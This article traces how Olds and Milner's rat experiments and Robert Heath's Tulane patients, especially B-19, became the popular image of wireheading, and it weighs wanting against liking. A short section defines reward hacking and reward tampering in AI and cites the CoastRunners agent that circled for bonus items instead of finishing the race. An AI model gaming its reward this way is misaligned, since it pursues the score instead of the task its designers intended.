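# How human pleasure-center experiments became the popular image of wireheading

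## The experiments and the words for them

Wireheading means stimulating one's own reward system directly. Most people who know the word picture someone with a wire in the brain's "pleasure center" who presses a button thousands of times, in ecstasy, and neglects everything else. Science fiction writers called this person a wirehead. Researchers in AI safety, who study how to keep AI from doing harm, later borrowed the word for machines that take control of their own reward.

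The popular image of wireheading draws on two lines of research. In Montreal in 1953, the psychologist James Olds and Peter Milner, a graduate student who had trained as an electrical engineer, found that rats would work to receive electric current in certain parts of the brain. In New Orleans, the psychiatrist Robert Heath of Tulane University was already putting electrodes into patients' brains, and he later gave a few patients a button to deliver the current themselves. The rats pressed their lever a great deal, but only the patients could describe how the stimulation felt, and they were few and ill.

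### How self-stimulation works

In intracranial self-stimulation, an animal or person triggers electrical stimulation of its own brain, usually with a lever or button. The method combines two older techniques. The Swiss physiologist Walter Hess had worked out how to fix electrodes permanently in a cat's brain so that he could stimulate it while the animal was awake and moving. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner had built a box in which an animal earns a reward by pressing a lever, and the experimenter gauges the strength of the reward by counting the presses.

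*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes how the electrodes and pedal worked together. A plastic carrier screwed to the rat's skull held a pair of silver wires, each a hundredth of an inch thick and bare only at the tip. When the rat stepped on the pedal, a weak alternating current, between 5 and 100 millionths of an ampere, reached its brain for at most half a second. To get more, the rat had to release the pedal and press again. This limit affected the famous press counts, because a rat had to press at least 120 times to get one minute of current.

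Press counts also have to be compared with a baseline. Rats in Olds's box stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour with no current, because it was where they stood to look out of the only opening. After that they pressed about five times an hour or less. With rewarding current, the rate rose to 200 or more an hour. When the current was unpleasant, they pressed two or three times and then stopped for good.

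### The discovery

Olds came to McGill University to work under the psychologist Donald Hebb. He knew the theory of learning well but had almost no experience with brains. Milner taught him to implant electrodes, and the two aimed at the reticular formation, a part of the midbrain involved in waking and sleep. On Olds's first attempt, the electrode ended up well forward of the target, according to *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015).

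According to Thompson's *James Olds* (1999), Olds went in one Sunday morning to check the setup for a test the next day. He put the rat in an open enclosure and gave it short bursts of current with a hand-held button. The rat kept returning to where it had received the last burst. This was a surprise, because researchers at Yale had recently found brain sites where current made animals avoid whatever they had just been doing.

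Olds's own account from 1956, which Thompson reprints at length, is less dramatic than the legend. The rat returned several times to the corner where it got the current, then went somewhere else and fell asleep. The next day it seemed keener, and the experimenters supposed that the current made it curious. They then gave it a pulse for every step toward a different corner, and it got there within five minutes. On a T-shaped runway it learned to turn right for current and later, with some guidance, to turn left. Finally, they kept food from it for 24 hours and put mash at the end of each arm of the T, with the current available halfway down the right arm. The rat stopped there every time and never went on to the food.

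Nobody knows exactly where that first electrode was. The rat died before the tests were over, and Norgren reports that Olds and Milner could not recover its brain and had only an X-ray of the skull. McGill University's *Remembering Peter M. Milner (1919–2018)* puts the tip in the lateral septal area, part of the septal region, which is deep in the front of the brain near the midline. In 1956 Olds wrote that it was in a nerve pathway from the rhinencephalon, an old part of the brain connected with smell. By 1970, in Caltech's *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, he wrote that it was in or near the hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain that helps to control hunger and thirst.

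The result was hard to repeat at first. Olds recalled in the Caltech essay that some rats with electrodes at or near the original point seemed to like the current and others seemed to dislike it. He and Milner therefore moved to a Skinner box, which Milner built because the laboratory had none. The first rat learned to stimulate itself within a few minutes and then did so about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the current after half an hour, the rat pressed the lever about seven more times and went to sleep. Olds and Milner published the finding in December 1954 in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*.

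Skeptics suggested that the current merely excited the rats, which could then easily hit the big pedal in their small box by accident, or that each pulse left something like an itch that the next one relieved. Olds responded by testing rats in mazes. Over four days of training, their average time on the first run of the day fell from more than 100 seconds to 12, although they had received no current since the day before. Excitement alone would not have taught them the route, and an itch from the last pulse would have faded overnight. Rats also crossed a floor that shocked their feet to reach the current, and they put up with more pain for it than hungry rats did for food. These tests make a strong case that the current worked as a reward, but they don't show what, if anything, the rats felt.

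### From reinforcement to pleasure

In the psychology of learning, a consequence reinforces an action if it makes the animal perform the action more often. A reward is the thing that has this effect, such as food or, here, the current. An experimenter can establish both by counting presses, but the count does not establish pleasure, which is a feeling. Psychologists of the day still moved easily from reinforcement to pleasure. Norgren writes that reinforcement was then a synonym for reward, "and reward meant pleasure."

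The 1954 paper used the term "positive reinforcement" in its title. Barbara (2019), in *Olds et Milner*, notes that a *Montreal Gazette* headline that same year credited McGill with finding the brain's pleasure area. Olds himself took up the word "pleasure" in his 1956 Scientific American article, *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, and that name stuck. The article's subtitle instead concerns the drives of hunger, thirst and sex, and suggests that "motivation, like sensation, has local centers in the brain."

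Olds had a theoretical reason to like the word "pleasure." The leading account of motivation, drive-reduction theory, held that discomfort pushes animals into action and that a reward is only relief from discomfort. The theory could not easily explain why a well-fed rat would work to switch on a stimulus. Olds argued in 1958 that his results gave a physiological basis to the older, hedonistic view that pleasure pulls behavior forward and pain pushes it. The results are good evidence that a reward can pull, but calling that pull pleasure needs a further step, because an animal can be drawn to something without enjoying it. Olds came close to saying this in his 1956 article, where he wrote that the lever let him translate the strength of the animal's "desire" into a rate of response. He had little evidence of what the rats felt. In the Caltech essay he remembered the first rat's "excited and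 happy look," and joked that he had gone among the rats and learned their language.

The word "center" is also misleading, because Olds reported in that essay that a quarter to a third of the points he tested in the rat brain supported self-stimulation. His 1958 figures range from about 200 presses an hour at the front of the forebrain to 5,000 in the rear of the hypothalamus and as many as 7,000 in one part of the midbrain. HuffPost's retelling attributed the 7,000 figure to the original experiment and called the site "a pleasure center."

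The sites also differed in whether the animal ever had enough. In *Cold war "Super-Pleasure"*, the historian Dror (2016) reconstructs how laboratory work after the Second World War produced the idea of a new pleasure, instant and insatiable. Olds's data support the description "insatiable" for only some electrodes. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. A rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed about 1,000 times when it had one hour a day at the pedal, and still only about 1,000 times when it had a full 24 hours.

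### Heath at Tulane

Heath's group also stimulated the septal region in many of its patients. Heath hoped to treat schizophrenia and other severe conditions, and The Conversation's *Drugs, robots and the pursuit of pleasure* dates his first records of pleasurable responses to 1952, a year before Olds's rat. Baumeister (2006), in *Serendipity and the cerebral localization of pleasure*, argues that Heath therefore saw the phenomenon first but failed to grasp its importance, at least in part because he already had fixed ideas about what causes schizophrenia. Norgren points out that two American researchers, Erna and Frederic Gibbs, had missed it too. In 1936 they made cats purr by stimulating a part of the hypothalamus where Olds later found some of the highest rates of self-stimulation. In 1952 Heath had not shown that anyone would work for the current, and Olds's animals could not say that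 it felt good. The popular image combines the two findings, but the Tulane experiments in which patients held the button themselves came only later. The human evidence was still thin in 1965, when *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a University of Michigan report, conceded that subjective reports from patients "have not been extensive."

### Wanting, liking and the vocabulary of AI

Neuroscientists now make a distinction that Olds skipped, between wanting, which is being driven to get something, and liking, which is enjoying it when it comes. The two depend on different brain systems, but they usually occur together, so it is natural to infer one from the other. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* (2023) quotes Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson's account, which ties wanting to large and robust systems that use the chemical messenger dopamine, and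 liking to smaller, more fragile systems that do not depend on it. Their "wanting," in quotation marks, is narrower than the everyday word. It is an urge triggered by a cue, and a person can have it without any considered wish for the thing.

To study liking in an animal, researchers need a measure other than how hard it works for a reward. One method is to run sugar water into a rat's mouth and watch its face, since rats respond to sweetness with rhythmic tongue movements. *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle* (2024), a review, describes this test and how interpretations of the lever experiments changed. Olds took intense pressing as a sign of pleasure, while later researchers took it as a sign of wanting, with or without liking. Some evidence for the later interpretation comes from people. L-DOPA, a medicine that sharply raises dopamine in the brain, does not raise ordinary people's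 ratings of their pleasure, according to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018). When people take amphetamine, the surge of dopamine predicts poorly how much they like the drug, but it better predicts how much more of it they want.

That evidence concerns drugs, so it bears on electrodes only indirectly, through the dopamine system that both are thought to engage. It does not show that Olds's rats felt no pleasure, but it does mean that a high press count cannot establish whether a rat or a person felt pleasure.

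In reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems by trial and error, a program scores what the system does, and training shifts the system toward behavior that scores higher. This score, called the reward signal, is a number. It resembles reinforcement in Skinner's sense much more than it resembles pleasure, so the AI terms don't raise the same question about feeling. Reward tampering means that an AI agent interferes with the process that computes or delivers its reward. Reward hacking is broader and includes every case where a system gets high reward in ways its designers did not intend. In AI writing, wireheading usually means that an agent takes control of its reward signal instead of doing its task.

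Popular accounts often blur these terms. The essay in The Conversation treats wireheading and reward hacking as the same thing, and its main example is a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. In 2016 researchers found that an AI player had learned to circle endlessly, collecting bonus items, instead of finishing the course. This is reward hacking, but the player didn't tamper with anything, because the game was still counting items as programmed. A closer match for the rat's electrode would be a player that changed its own score in the computer's memory.

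The main dates in the story are these:

- 1954: Olds and Milner publish the rat experiments they had begun the year before.
- 1963: Heath and his colleagues publish papers on patients who pressed buttons to stimulate their own brains.
- 1969: Larry Niven's story "Death by Ecstasy" features the wirehead.
- 1972: Heath's group reports on the patient known as B-19.
- 1986: Physicians describe a woman who stimulated her own thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, for whole days at home.
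- 2000s onward: Writers on AI take up "wireheading" for machines that seize their own reward.

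## What the Tulane patients did and what they said they felt

Heath's program at Tulane ran for three decades from 1950 and involved about 100 patients, according to Baumeister's *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (2000). Very few of them were given a button to stimulate their own brains. The four most relevant patients here are two whom Heath described in December 1963, a man in an experiment that Heath's group published in April 1963, and the patient known as B-19, whose case Heath published in 1972.

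Most of the program's patients came from the back wards of state mental hospitals. Heath and his co-workers drilled through the skull with dental burrs, guided electrodes to chosen sites and left them there, at first for days and later for years. This description comes from the journalists Judith Hooper and Dick Teresi, as reported in Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*. Heath first used the electrodes to record brain signals and learn which sites were associated with rage, fear, pain or pleasure. Later he sent current through them and came to believe that stimulating the septal region could relieve depression, delusions and suicidal urges.

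The buttons had a medical purpose. The neuroscientists Morten Kringelbach and Kent Berridge explain in Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* that patients who were nearly catatonic with despair would smile, talk and even giggle under stimulation, but their symptoms came back when the current stopped. A button let a patient renew the effect whenever he felt the urge. Unlike a healthy rat at a lever, these patients had an illness to relieve, so they had a reason to press even if the current gave them no special pleasure.

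Heath also used the term "septal region" loosely. According to *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes*, a case report on a patient with epilepsy, his definition included the septal nuclei, where rats will work for electrical stimulation, and several neighboring structures, among them the inner parts of the ventral striatum. The ventral striatum contains the nucleus accumbens, which receives dopamine and is central to current research on wanting. By modern anatomy, B-19's electrode was probably in or near the accumbens. A "septal" electrode in a Tulane patient may therefore have stimulated different tissue than one in Olds's rats.

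### The two patients of 1963

Heath (1963), in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, described one patient with narcolepsy, an illness that makes people fall asleep abruptly during the day, and one with psychomotor epilepsy, whose seizures disturb awareness and behavior. The man with narcolepsy had a small stimulator with buttons that stimulated different points in his brain. A built-in counter recorded how often he pressed each button over seventeen weeks.

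A patient with narcolepsy most often pressed the button that stimulated a point in his septal region, according to brain-implant researcher José Delgado's summary of the case in *Toward a Psychocivilized Society* (1969). The patient said this button made him feel "good," as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could not reach the orgasm and often felt impatient and anxious. Pressing the button also greatly relieved his narcolepsy.

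So this man had at least three possible reasons to press: the current felt good, it seemed to be leading to something better, and it helped keep him awake. The counter combined presses made for all these reasons into one total. His impatience makes it especially hard to read that total as a measure of pleasure, because a person who keeps falling just short of a climax may press more often than one who reaches it.

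He had the device for seventeen weeks, far longer than any session with B-19. The main lasting effect Delgado mentions is an improvement in the man's illness.

Accounts conflict about the patient with epilepsy. Delgado writes that this patient also enjoyed septal stimulation, pressed the septal button at the highest rate and often had sexual thoughts while doing so. In another common version, the patient most often pressed the button for a site in the thalamus, where stimulation was irritating rather than pleasant, to try to catch a memory that the current almost brought back.

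The thalamic version fits better with Heath's own conclusion. He wrote in the abstract of the 1963 paper that patients will stimulate some brain regions at a high frequency "for reasons other than to obtain a pleasurable response." A patient who kept pressing an irritating button to recover a memory would be a clear example. Heath would have had less reason to stress this point if both patients had pressed most at a septal site they enjoyed, but he would still have had some, because the man with narcolepsy already had reasons besides pleasure. The conflicting accounts are therefore not a safe basis for any claim about which site the second patient preferred.

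In 1963, in his main report on patients who could press buttons to stimulate their own brains, Heath warned that frequent pressing did not necessarily mean that a patient felt pleasure. Much of his later writing, though, fits Kringelbach and Berridge's description of him as someone who pushed the pleasure interpretation to its limit.

### A lever and a button in the laboratory

Earlier that year, *Intracranial Self-Stimulation in Man* (Bishop, Elder and Heath, 1963) had described an experiment much closer to the animal work. The researchers placed electrodes in eight structures in the brain of a 35-year-old man with schizophrenia. These included the septal area, the amygdala (which has a large role in fear and other emotions) and the head of the caudate nucleus (part of a system that helps control movement and learning).

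According to Koivuniemi and Otto's *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* (2014), the researchers classed the electrodes as "rewarding" or "aversive" and gave the man a lever and a button, each of which activated one electrode. During the experiment, they changed which electrode each control activated and the settings of the electrical current.

A person might press a lever because it is there, because he is bored, or because a doctor is watching and seems to want him to, so a simple count of presses cannot show why he pressed it. In this design, if his preference moves from the lever to the button when the rewarding electrode is switched to the button, the current is guiding his choice. Koivuniemi and Otto conclude that the stimulation clearly influenced the man's behavior.

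That result supports using the word "reward" in the behavioral sense that Skinner and Olds used, but it does not show how the current felt. The researchers also had firm expectations, because others had already steered rats, cats, dogs, goats, monkeys and dolphins in this way.

Koivuniemi and Otto, writing about ethics, use the case as their clear example of mind control. Bishop and colleagues called the man "clearly nonnormal" and never stated that he had consented or understood the experiment's purpose. This matters for the evidence as well as the ethics, because if a man does not know what an experiment is for, his pressing may partly reflect what he thinks the staff want.

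### B-19

The famous counts come from B-19, a 24-year-old man. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) reports that he had been hospitalized repeatedly for chronic suicidal depression and that his doctors found he also had temporal lobe epilepsy. He had a history of drug abuse and was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part. Heath hoped to relieve his depression and change his sexual orientation.

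Heath implanted electrodes in several regions of B-19's brain and, for limited periods, gave him a push-button device that could stimulate them. B-19 soon concentrated on the septal region. Heath reported that B-19 stimulated it 1,200 times on one occasion, 1,500 on another and 900 on a third. B-19 protested each time the staff took the device away.

B-19 made 1,500 presses in a single three-hour session, or one every 7.2 seconds. In another three-hour session he made 1,200, or one every nine seconds. If the remaining session was equally long, its 900 presses came twelve seconds apart. These are averages, and he may well have pressed in bursts with pauses between them.

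B-19 pressed 3,600 times across the three sessions, but fewer than 2,000 times in each, so "thousands of times" is accurate only for the total.

B-19 pressed once every seven seconds for three hours, and it is hard to imagine a person doing this with a device that had no effect on him. But his highest rate, 500 presses an hour, was not especially fast by the standards of Olds's laboratory. Olds's septal rat pressed about twice as fast in its daily hour at the pedal, and his fastest hypothalamic rat would have matched all of B-19's recorded presses in less than two hours.

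Press rates are a crude way to compare a rat with a person, because they depend on how long each press keeps the current on and how long its effect lasts. Someone who gets a long pulse, or a feeling that lingers, has less reason to press again at once. Still, the comparison is enough to show that B-19's behavior did not match that of Olds's most extreme animals.

The counts also don't show that B-19's appetite for the current was unlimited, because each session ended only when someone took the device from him. Olds found his septal rat's limit only by leaving it with the pedal for a full day. Three hours was too short to find out whether B-19 would have slowed down, stopped to eat or gone to sleep.

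Heath wrote that B-19 reported "feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth (good will)" and sexual arousal. Moan and Heath say that B-19 reported pleasure, euphoria, relaxation, confidence and sexual motivation, and that observers saw these states too. BLTC's *Dr Robert Heath*, a page on a site that campaigns for engineered happiness, quotes the strongest description from their paper. By the end of a session, they wrote, B-19 was experiencing "an almost overwhelming euphoria and elation," and the staff had to disconnect him despite his vigorous protests.

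So the ecstasy in the popular image was in the clinical literature from the start. But the descriptions are in the two clinicians' words, and they had an interest in the current feeling good to B-19, because the treatment they went on to give him relied on his pleasant responses.

B-19 was also severely depressed, had been in custody and depended on Heath for his care, so he had reasons to tell Heath what Heath hoped to hear. For someone who has been suicidal for years, even relief from a low mood might feel, and look, like elation. That would be a real benefit to him, but we could learn little from it about what the same current would do for someone who was already content.

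In his 1973 book *Brain Control*, the neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein criticized Heath, Delgado and others for sloppy research and inflated results. In a later interview for the Scientific American essay on B-19, he accused Heath of a "lack of controls" and of "reading what he wanted into the data."

The most useful control would have been a blinded session, in which neither B-19 nor the person watching him knew whether the button was live. Without it, we cannot separate the effect of the current from the effect of expecting it. This weakens the reports of "euphoria" most, because a hopeful observer is more likely to misjudge a patient's mood than to miscount button presses or misread an angry protest.

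### How often stimulation felt good

B-19 became famous because his response was dramatic, so he is a poor guide to what an electrode usually does. A larger series that Delgado summarizes is a better guide. Its 65 patients, who had schizophrenia or Parkinson's disease, had a total of 643 electrode contacts, mostly in the front part of the brain. The investigators sorted the contacts by how the patients responded.

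| Response to stimulation | Contacts | Share of 643 |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed, at ease, a feeling of well-being, sometimes a little sleepy | 360 | 56% |
| Definite good mood, frequent smiling, slight euphoria; patients sometimes wanted more | 31 | 5% |
| Euphoria beyond normal limits, laughing out loud; patients wanted more | 8 | 1% |
| "Orgasm": enjoyment, then complete satisfaction | 3 | 0.5% |
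| Mixed: occasional pleasure or displeasure from the same area | 38 | 6% |
| Unpleasant: anxiety, sadness, depression, fear, emotional outbursts | about 200 | 31% |

Mild well-being was by far the most common result. Fear, sadness and other unpleasant reactions came next, at nearly a third of the contacts. Only eight contacts produced the response most people would expect from a wire in the pleasure center, about one for every 25 that produced an unpleasant reaction.

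Surgeons chose the electrode sites, mostly toward the front of the brain, so these shares don't give the odds that a randomly placed electrode would produce pleasure. The figures also count contacts rather than patients. One patient could have had several of the eight strongly euphoric contacts, so fewer than eight patients may have felt such euphoria. As with B-19, the categories depend on how observers interpreted the responses of seriously ill patients.

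When stimulated at the three contacts in the "orgasm" group, patients first expressed enjoyment, then were completely satisfied and wanted no more stimulation for some time. If they had held a button, they would presumably have pressed it a few times and stopped. The man with narcolepsy pressed his septal button more than any other, even though it frustrated him by making him feel an orgasm approaching that never came. Ranking the sites by press count would therefore probably have put the most satisfying ones near the bottom.

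Stimulating the septal region had varied effects. Delgado describes a group of 23 patients with schizophrenia in whom it increased alertness, and only sometimes made them more talkative, euphoric or pleased. In 1964 Heath reported varying degrees of sexual arousal from septal stimulation in 54 patients, but never an orgasm, according to *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes*. The closest report to an orgasm came when doctors injected the chemical messenger acetylcholine into the septal region of two patients with epilepsy. Their mood changed from low to content and euphoric, and Delgado mentions "some orgastic sensations."

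These figures suggest that B-19's response was unusual but believable. A small number of electrodes did make patients laugh and ask for more, but most sites produced a much milder response and many produced an unpleasant one. The popular image wrongly presents the first response as what happens whenever current reaches the right "center."

### Did B-19 like the current or only want it?

Kringelbach and Berridge argue that the classic "pleasure electrodes," including B-19's, made people want more stimulation but gave them little or no pleasure. If they are right, B-19 pressed 1,500 times because the current created an urge to press again.

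Their case begins with animal studies. They and their colleagues found that mice with unusually high levels of dopamine in their brains ran faster toward something sweet but licked their lips no more often when they got it, and if anything less. Rats without dopamine would starve unless someone fed them, but still licked their lips when sweet things were placed in their mouths. Both results fit the link between dopamine and wanting.

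Electrodes gave a similar result. When current raised dopamine in a rat's nucleus accumbens, the rat ate and drank more but appeared to dislike the food, shaking its head and wiping its mouth as rats do when something tastes bitter.

According to Kringelbach and Berridge, stimulation gave at least one patient a strong desire to drink, and it gave B-19 and others an urge for sex. Researchers at the time took the sexual urge as a sign of pleasure, although an urge is a form of wanting. Kringelbach and Berridge say they searched the literature extensively and never found evidence that a patient with one of these electrodes found it expressly pleasurable. They note that B-19 never exclaimed, "Oh, that feels nice!"

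Some modern evidence supports them. In 2008 Thomas Schlaepfer and colleagues reported on patients with depression who had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens. The patients usually could not tell whether the current was on. The researchers saw no sign of liking, but they did see new interest in doing things. One man suddenly remarked that he was in Cologne and had never visited its cathedral, and he went there the day after his operation. A woman said she would like to take up bowling again, which she had last enjoyed twelve years before.

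These cases show that stimulation near B-19's site can affect motivation without producing noticeable pleasure. However, they are not a close match for B-19, who plainly noticed something, since he picked out one button among several and objected when he lost it. The current he received must have had different effects from the current those patients could not detect, and it may also have felt good.

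The simplest reason to doubt that B-19 wanted the current without enjoying it is that he reportedly said he enjoyed it. Heath listed pleasure first among the feelings that B-19 reported, and Kringelbach and Berridge quote that passage. Heath's summary doesn't quote B-19 directly, but doctors usually summarize what patients tell them in case reports, so the lack of an exclamation is weak evidence that B-19 never made one.

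Of the other feelings on the list, sexual arousal and a desire for more stimulation fit wanting at least as well as liking. Relaxation fits liking better, because a person with a craving is usually restless, as the man with narcolepsy was when he felt impatient and anxious. Moan and Heath describe B-19 as relaxed, confident and euphoric, and only his protests at the end sound like frustration.

The rat experiments also leave open whether the current itself was pleasant. They show that it did not make sweet food more pleasant, but a person can be in an excellent mood without food tasting better than usual.

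Some patients did say that stimulation felt good, so the claim that none found these electrodes expressly pleasurable is too strong, unless it applies to a very narrow set of sites. The man with narcolepsy said his septal button made him feel good. Delgado's patients were more emphatic, although their electrodes were in the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain. A 36-year-old woman with epilepsy felt a pleasant tingling down the left side of her body and said she enjoyed it "very much."

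Delgado's best evidence comes from an 11-year-old boy with severe epilepsy. During a recorded 90-minute interview, Delgado's team stimulated various points in the boy's brain for five seconds at a time, about four minutes apart and in a predetermined order. The boy had been silent for five minutes when they first stimulated one point on the left temporal lobe. He then exclaimed that they could keep him there longer when they gave him these stimulations, and added, "I like those." After eight of the sixteen stimulations of that point, he said he felt good. He made no such remarks during the 22 minutes when the team stimulated other points. Delgado also compared how often the boy expressed pleasure before and after the onset of stimulation, and calculated that a difference as large as the one he found would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand.

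This is much closer to a controlled test than anything in the accounts of B-19, because the other points served as a comparison. It is also the sort of spontaneous remark that Kringelbach and Berridge looked for in B-19's case and did not find. It shows that current in the brain can make a person say, unprompted, that he likes it, but not that current in the septal region does so. Kringelbach and Berridge could accept it without giving up their view of the classic sites, because they already accept that some electrodes produce pleasure. One of their own patients, an amputee with pain in his missing limb, felt deep pleasure as well as relief when they stimulated an area in his brain stem.

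They also have a reply to the reports of pleasure. Someone who feels a sudden surge of wanting may find everything around him more attractive and mistake this for pleasure, because the two normally come together. B-19 could then have sincerely said that he felt pleasure and been wrong. This is possible, but if a patient's sincere report of pleasure doesn't count against the theory, it is hard to see what a patient could have said that would.

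A critic might instead distrust Heath and set aside his descriptions. That would remove the main evidence for pleasure, but also the reports of sexual urges that the wanting interpretation relies on. Only the press counts and the patients' protests would remain, and they fit both views, since a person may press repeatedly and complain when the stimulation stops either because each pulse is delightful or because he feels driven to.

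The most reasonable conclusion is that B-19 strongly wanted the stimulation and probably enjoyed it too, though how much he enjoyed it is much less certain. The phrase about overwhelming euphoria comes from two clinicians who had a treatment to defend, and Heath's own remark from 1963 implies that the number of times B-19 pressed the button cannot confirm it. To settle the matter, someone would have had to ask B-19 during each session how pleasant the last pulse was and, separately, how much he wanted the next one. They would also have had to switch the current off in some sessions without telling him or the person asking.

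## Where the stories of starvation and self-neglect come from

In the most frightening version of the popular image, a person keeps stimulating his brain until he dies. B-19's sessions were far too short for that. The idea of starvation comes from experiments in which hungry rats had to choose between food and brain stimulation. The idea of self-neglect comes mostly from one woman in the 1980s who had an electrode in her brain to treat chronic pain.

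### How fast and how long the rats pressed

The figure of 7,000 presses an hour in later books matches the highest rate that Olds reported in 1958. One of his rats, with an electrode at the back of the hypothalamus, pressed about 5,000 times an hour in daily one-hour tests for 15 days, and never slowed down within the hour. Another, with an electrode just below the septal region, pressed about 750 times an hour and was just as steady. Olds wrote that such rates lasted for months, or as long as he kept testing, but a rat on this schedule spent 23 hours of every day away from the pedal.

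The all-day runs came from separate tests with lower rates. The rat that pressed for 26 hours averaged a little over 2,000 presses an hour, or somewhat more than 52,000 in total. A Macmillan textbook caption, *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, combines the two results in its description of some of Olds's rats pressing for 24 hours without rest, "as often as 5,000 times per hour." A student could easily conclude from this that a rat made 120,000 presses in a day.

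In HuffPost's excerpt from his book, the neuroscientist David Linden gives the correct rate for the 24-hour runs, then adds that the rats "had to be unhooked from the apparatus to prevent death by self-starvation." But the 26-hour run ended when the rat fell asleep. Olds wrote that rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus went on for as long as their bodies could stand it, which is a claim about exhaustion. He was measuring how long they would press, and his results don't show whether a rat would have starved with food beside it.

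Later writers combined exhaustion and starvation. The medical review *Brain stimulation and reward* (1979) mentions only exhaustion, though it includes human beings among the animals that stimulate themselves. But Arvanitogiannis's encyclopedia entry, *Reinforcement or Reward in Learning*, describes the rat as a "craven voluptuary" that will press "to the point of starvation or exhaustion."

Even the fastest pressing is an uncertain guide to how much a rat wants the current, because the rate depends heavily on the settings. *Biophysics of Intracranial Self-Stimulation*, Angermeier and Neill's report on work they finished in 1967, describes a rat that could eat freely outside its 90-minute sessions. Its electrode was in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibers that runs through the side of the hypothalamus. As they raised the frequency of the current, the rat pressed faster up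 to a point and then more slowly. With larger doses of current per press, it tried to get away from the lever. In the same session it might approach the lever and ejaculate, and also cry out, defecate and back away. This was only one rat, but its electrode was in the part of the brain where the most extreme behavior occurs, and it plainly disliked some of the stimulation.

### Hungry rats with two levers

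The starvation story goes back to two papers from 1965. In the first, Spies gave food-deprived rats a series of choices between food and current. Rats with electrodes in the lateral (outer) hypothalamus chose the current even after long periods without food, but rats with electrodes elsewhere did not. In the second, Routtenberg and Lindy let rats press freely for either reward. Shizgal writes in *On the neural computation of utility*, a review of brain stimulation research, that the rats worked for the current and gave up their "sole daily opportunity to eat."

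A rat that chose the current over food every day would eventually die, so the stories of starvation have a basis. To explain why a hungry rat would ignore food, Spies suggested that the current imitated the brain's signal that food had arrived, so the rat no longer felt hungry. Routtenberg and Lindy thought that the current might suppress eating by changing the rat's temperature and blood sugar and making it more active. The other possibility was that the rat was still hungry but preferred the current.

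Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, tried to distinguish between these explanations. They tested 16 rats that pressed reliably for current, after setting the current for each rat to the level that produced the fastest pressing without convulsions or disruptive movements. The rats could then get water for only about half an hour a day, by pressing a lever for a tenth of a milliliter at a time. Once their pressing was steady, the experimenters switched on a second lever on the opposite wall that delivered current, and for four days the rats could use either lever. After a two-week rest with plenty of food and water, the same rats repeated the procedure with food pellets in place of water.

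Rossi and Stutz counted a rat as depriving itself if it pressed for food or water less than half as often as before on all four days and showed no recovery over that time. Eight of the 16 rats met this standard and neglected both food and water almost completely, while the other eight kept eating and drinking.

| Where the electrode was | Rats | Neglected food and water | Kept eating and drinking |
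|---|---|---|---|
| Medial forebrain bundle | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Around the lateral hypothalamus, outside the bundle | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Preoptic area, in front of the hypothalamus | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Septal region | 3 | 0 | 3 |

To find out whether the current suppressed the rats' appetite, the experimenters recorded the exact timing of each rat's stimulation on days when it could choose between stimulation and food or water. Later they played the same pattern back into its brain while only the food or water lever was working. If the current made a rat feel full, or upset its body in some other way, the rat should have pressed less for food and water during the replay. But the rats pressed about as much as they did with no current at all. They had therefore neglected food because they were busy pressing for stimulation, which they preferred.

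Other experiments count against the idea that the current switches off hunger. In *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962), all the rats that began to eat when stimulated also pressed at high rates for the same current. Rossi and Stutz looked for stimulation-induced eating in their own animals and did not find it, so their electrodes were probably stimulating something that had little to do with hunger.

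Rossi and Stutz could not say whether the medial forebrain bundle is special in itself or just gives the strongest reward. The rats that neglected food had also pressed for current much faster than the others before they had to choose between the two. Separating the explanations would require finding a site outside the bundle and the neighboring midbrain where rats press equally fast, and Rossi and Stutz knew of no one who had found one.

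B-19's electrode was in what Heath called the septal region. All three rats with septal electrodes went on eating and drinking, and Olds's septal rat also stopped stimulating itself after a while. The story of the patient who would starve at the button therefore combines B-19 with rats whose electrodes were elsewhere in the brain.

### Why a short session can starve a rat

The feeding schedule matters as much as the brain stimulation. Rossi and Stutz's rats had half an hour a day to get everything they needed, and the choice days added up to only two hours for each reward. Suppose a rat would press for current for 40 minutes and then eat. It would only eat late if food were always available, but in a half-hour session it would get no food until the next day, when it would face the same choice again. The experimenter would record a rat that starves itself, although it would have started eating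 ten minutes after the session ended.

A hungry rat is likely to put off eating partly because the current arrives as soon as the rat presses the lever. With the levers on opposite walls, the rat also has to interrupt this rewarding activity to get food. This can't be the whole explanation, since half of the rats managed to use both levers.

A rat also soon gets full when it eats, but pressing for current has no similar limit. When Shizgal and a colleague let a large amount of sugar water collect in rats' stomachs, the current kept all or most of its value, but the sugar water lost much of its appeal and some rats came to dislike it. A rat with an electrode in the right part of the hypothalamus may find the thousandth pulse as attractive as the first, and may press for half an hour without reaching a natural break.

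Each pulse also seems to increase the desire for another. Shizgal describes two experiments in which thirsty rats chose between water and current. If they had received some current shortly before the choice, they took the current. Otherwise they took the water. They were equally thirsty in both cases, so the recent pulses had changed their choice. A rat that is already pressing gets another pulse every second or so, which renews the desire. After a break, it might choose water or food instead.

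Hunger doesn't always help a rat choose food over stimulation. Olds found that at some sites, rats pressed more for current when they were hungry. After 24 hours without food, one rat pressed three times as much at a low current, though the difference disappeared when Olds raised the current. At such sites, going without food might make it even harder for a rat to stop pressing.

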